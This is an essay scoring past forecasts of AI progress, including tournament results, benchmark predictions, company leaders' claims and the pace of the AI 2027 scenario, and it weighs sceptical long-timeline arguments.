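It is too early to score a forecast of AGI in 2047, but researchers can score shorter-term forecasts by the same groups. In mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

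Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did far better than either group expected on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY). The superforecasters underestimated progress more, so a good record in politics or economics was little help in predicting AI.

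In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the 18 months before October 2026. Some of his examples are his own forecasts from the institute's expert panel.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
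| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 |

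The last result is provisional, because mathematicians may need years to validate OpenAI's claimed solution. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, was one of the few who expected this sort of progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. While a score is low, doubling it from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as doubling it from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a rise of two points and expects two more will forecast far too low.

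Some forecasters did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 points above the forecast. So the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" fits the longer forecasts but is too harsh for these.

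### Where they were too fast

The people who run AI companies have tended to make the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent public predictions, five of which it had settled by August. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong:

- AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
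- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

Some of these forecasts missed narrowly, but Hinton's was wrong by a much wider margin. At the end of 2025, people were mocking OpenAI's talk of a "year of agents", but 80,000 Hours reports that a few months later, many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful. Amodei's 90% forecast came true at some companies within about a year, including the one that He and colleagues studied, although nobody has shown that it holds for all code.

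When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. If the same factor of one to three applies to longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years from October 2026 becomes two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035. Only the first three months of that range fall before the end of 2028. But nobody has tested the rule over such long periods, and leaders may be better or worse at judging them.

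Some outsiders who made confident predictions were also wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Victor Taelin, a programmer, bet up to $100,000 that his own company's system would be AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a system that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave 60% odds that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. If OpenAI's claimed solution is correct, McLau's prediction was nine months too early, and those of most surveyed AI researchers were decades too late.

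Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, meaning roughly what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction precise enough to test and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The deadline is only a few months away, and METR found that AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people.

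### How fast is the world moving compared with AI 2027?

AI 2027 is unusually easy to score because it contains so many predictions with dates. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace. According to Todd, the figure was 70–90% by the project's August update.

Whether AI would surpass people by the end of 2028 depends on where in this range the pace falls. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and has AI surpassing people by the end of 2027, 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those events would take 51 months, ending in mid-2029. At 90%, they would take 37 months, ending in spring 2028. Reaching the same point by December 2028 requires a pace of at least 73% (33/45). This calculation assumes that the pace relative to the scenario stays constant, but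 the scenario speeds up sharply once AI automates research, so a small early delay could either disappear or grow.

By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was ahead of the scenario in speeding up AI research. They calculate that if METR's estimates are right, the speedup is already as large as the scenario had expected five months later. The 65% figure measures something different, so AI could be behind schedule on most of the scenario's predictions but ahead in helping researchers.

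In a discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it had earlier erred in the other direction, by overestimating how much AI helped programmers in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published its trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI.

Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. One of the graders confirmed in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead.

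It is also unclear what the scenario's date represented. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland says it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes it as the authors' single most likely date, which was earlier than their median. If Todd is right, the authors thought things would probably take longer, and they should have expected a pace somewhat below 100% of the scenario's.

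Their methods have changed as well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

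They now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers. They estimate how quickly u − 1 doubles, where u is the speed-up. Going from twice as fast to 20 times as fast raises u − 1 from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), so reaching 20 by the end of 2028 would require a doubling about every six months. The speed-up is closer to what they want to predict than a time horizon is, but they overestimated it for early 2025, and programmers themselves are bad at judging it.

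### Do the errors support the objection from missing feedback?

If AI learns quickly only where it gets good feedback, forecasters should have underestimated its progress on checkable tasks and overestimated its progress in real jobs. The record largely fits this pattern. The biggest surprises came in mathematics, programming and hacking. All three benchmarks that AI beat in the 2022 tournament have answer keys. On AI Forecast Ledger's list, the only success is about a maths competition, and three of the four failures are about real jobs.

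Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend predicted. This is the one case where someone has compared the forecasts with messy work, and the gap between forecast and result was growing.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who scored predictions made in December 2024 had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. If benchmarks made AI look better than it was, one would expect benchmark scores to beat the forecasts and revenue to fall short. Customers paid more than almost anyone predicted, so AI must be useful outside tests. But they may be paying mainly for help with programming, where results can be checked, and the revenue totals don't show how much comes from messier work. Revenue is therefore evidence against the view that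 AI is good only at benchmarks, which few careful critics hold, but we can infer little from it about whether AI can learn to run a sales team.

The correct forecasts about the wider economy are even less informative. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. But AI revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of the world economy, so even someone who had predicted AI's abilities and revenue perfectly would have forecast almost no change in GDP. We therefore can't tell from these forecasts whether AI is poor at messy work or few companies have put it to full use.

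Another problem is that forecasting errors will cluster in checkable tasks because the questions are mostly about such tasks. A forecasting question needs a clear answer by a fixed date, and benchmarks provide one. Hardly anyone asks whether AI will choose good markets for software companies in 2026, because no one would know how to settle it. Of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored, three were about benchmarks and two about how much people use or pay for AI. Both of his misses were about benchmarks, but that would happen 30% of the time even if misses were equally likely on all five.

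The two lists also draw on different forecasters. AI Forecast Ledger says it logs the "loudest" predictions, and people get attention by promising a lot soon. Todd looks mainly at survey medians, which are usually cautious. This explains how the first list can show that forecasters expected progress too early, and the second that they expected it too late.

Long forecasts can also be proved wrong long before they can be proved right. For example, a prediction that AI won't solve a famous problem until 2054 can fail in 2026. Sceptics who expect AGI in the 2040s will therefore look either wrong or unproven for the next 15 years, however good their reasons are, while people who predict AGI by 2028 will soon know whether they were right.

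### Karpathy changes his mind

Karpathy's view of coding agents changed faster than any of these forecasts. 80,000 Hours quotes a summary of his October 2025 position that agents were slop and would take another decade to make work. In December, after trying newer agents, he compared the change in programming to a magnitude-nine earthquake. He wrote that programming was "being dramatically refactored" and that programmers were contributing less and less of the code.

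His October and December statements are about different things. In October he was judging when agents would work like an employee. In December he was describing how much they helped one of the world's best programmers, who could tell them what to build and catch their mistakes. A tool can transform a job well before it can do the job alone, so the December statement doesn't mean that his estimate of a decade shrank to two months. His mistake was still serious, because he knows the technology as well as nearly anyone and missed a large improvement that was weeks away.

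### Two long forecasts

In 2025, Epoch AI published Ege Erdil's essay *The case for multidecade AI timelines*, which 80,000 Hours calls probably the most influential case against AGI soon. Erdil argues that AI is good at reasoning, which people find hard, but poor at things they find easy, such as keeping a long project on track. He thinks the missing skills will take far more compute and data. He also doubts that AI can speed up its own development much through software alone, because research requires experiments that need chips.

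METR's findings at Anthropic count against the second argument, since progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. Erdil could accept this and keep most of his view, because a doubling of speed is still far from an explosion. The evidence supports his first argument better, since AI has solved open problems in mathematics while agents at OpenAI still often need help with a few hours of ordinary research.

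Erdil still expects AI to transform society, according to 80,000 Hours. He also co-founded Mechanize, which builds practice environments to fix models' failures one at a time. That business fits his view that AI will need a lot of training in each skill, but if it succeeds, it could make his own forecast too long.

Other sceptics are much more confident. In a forum post from October 2025, one put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, close to the figure in the sceptical essay published a month later. The author argued that language models need too many examples, cope badly with anything new, and do well on benchmarks partly because benchmarks are limited to tasks that a program can grade.

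Part of this confidence comes from the author's definition of AGI, which requires an AI to learn from as little data as a person does. An AI that could do every office job after reading a million times more than any employee would not count. A critic replied that AI could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people do. In that case, the forecast could be correct even though AGI, as most people define it, had arrived.

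The author made one claim that others could test. The author said that mathematicians were using language models only as a search engine, but that a model that could read the literature and produce new proofs when asked would have had a new idea. AI met that standard within a year. Six of its solutions to open problems passed checks that Epoch AI had designed in advance. The argument about learning from few examples has not been refuted.

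A probability below 0.1% leaves almost no room for such surprises. If there is a 1% chance that the sceptic's reasoning is badly wrong, and a 20% chance of AGI within seven years in that case, that alone gives 0.2%, twice the sceptic's limit. Erdil's longer timeline doesn't have this weakness, because a forecaster can expect AGI in the 2040s and still give it a few per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028.
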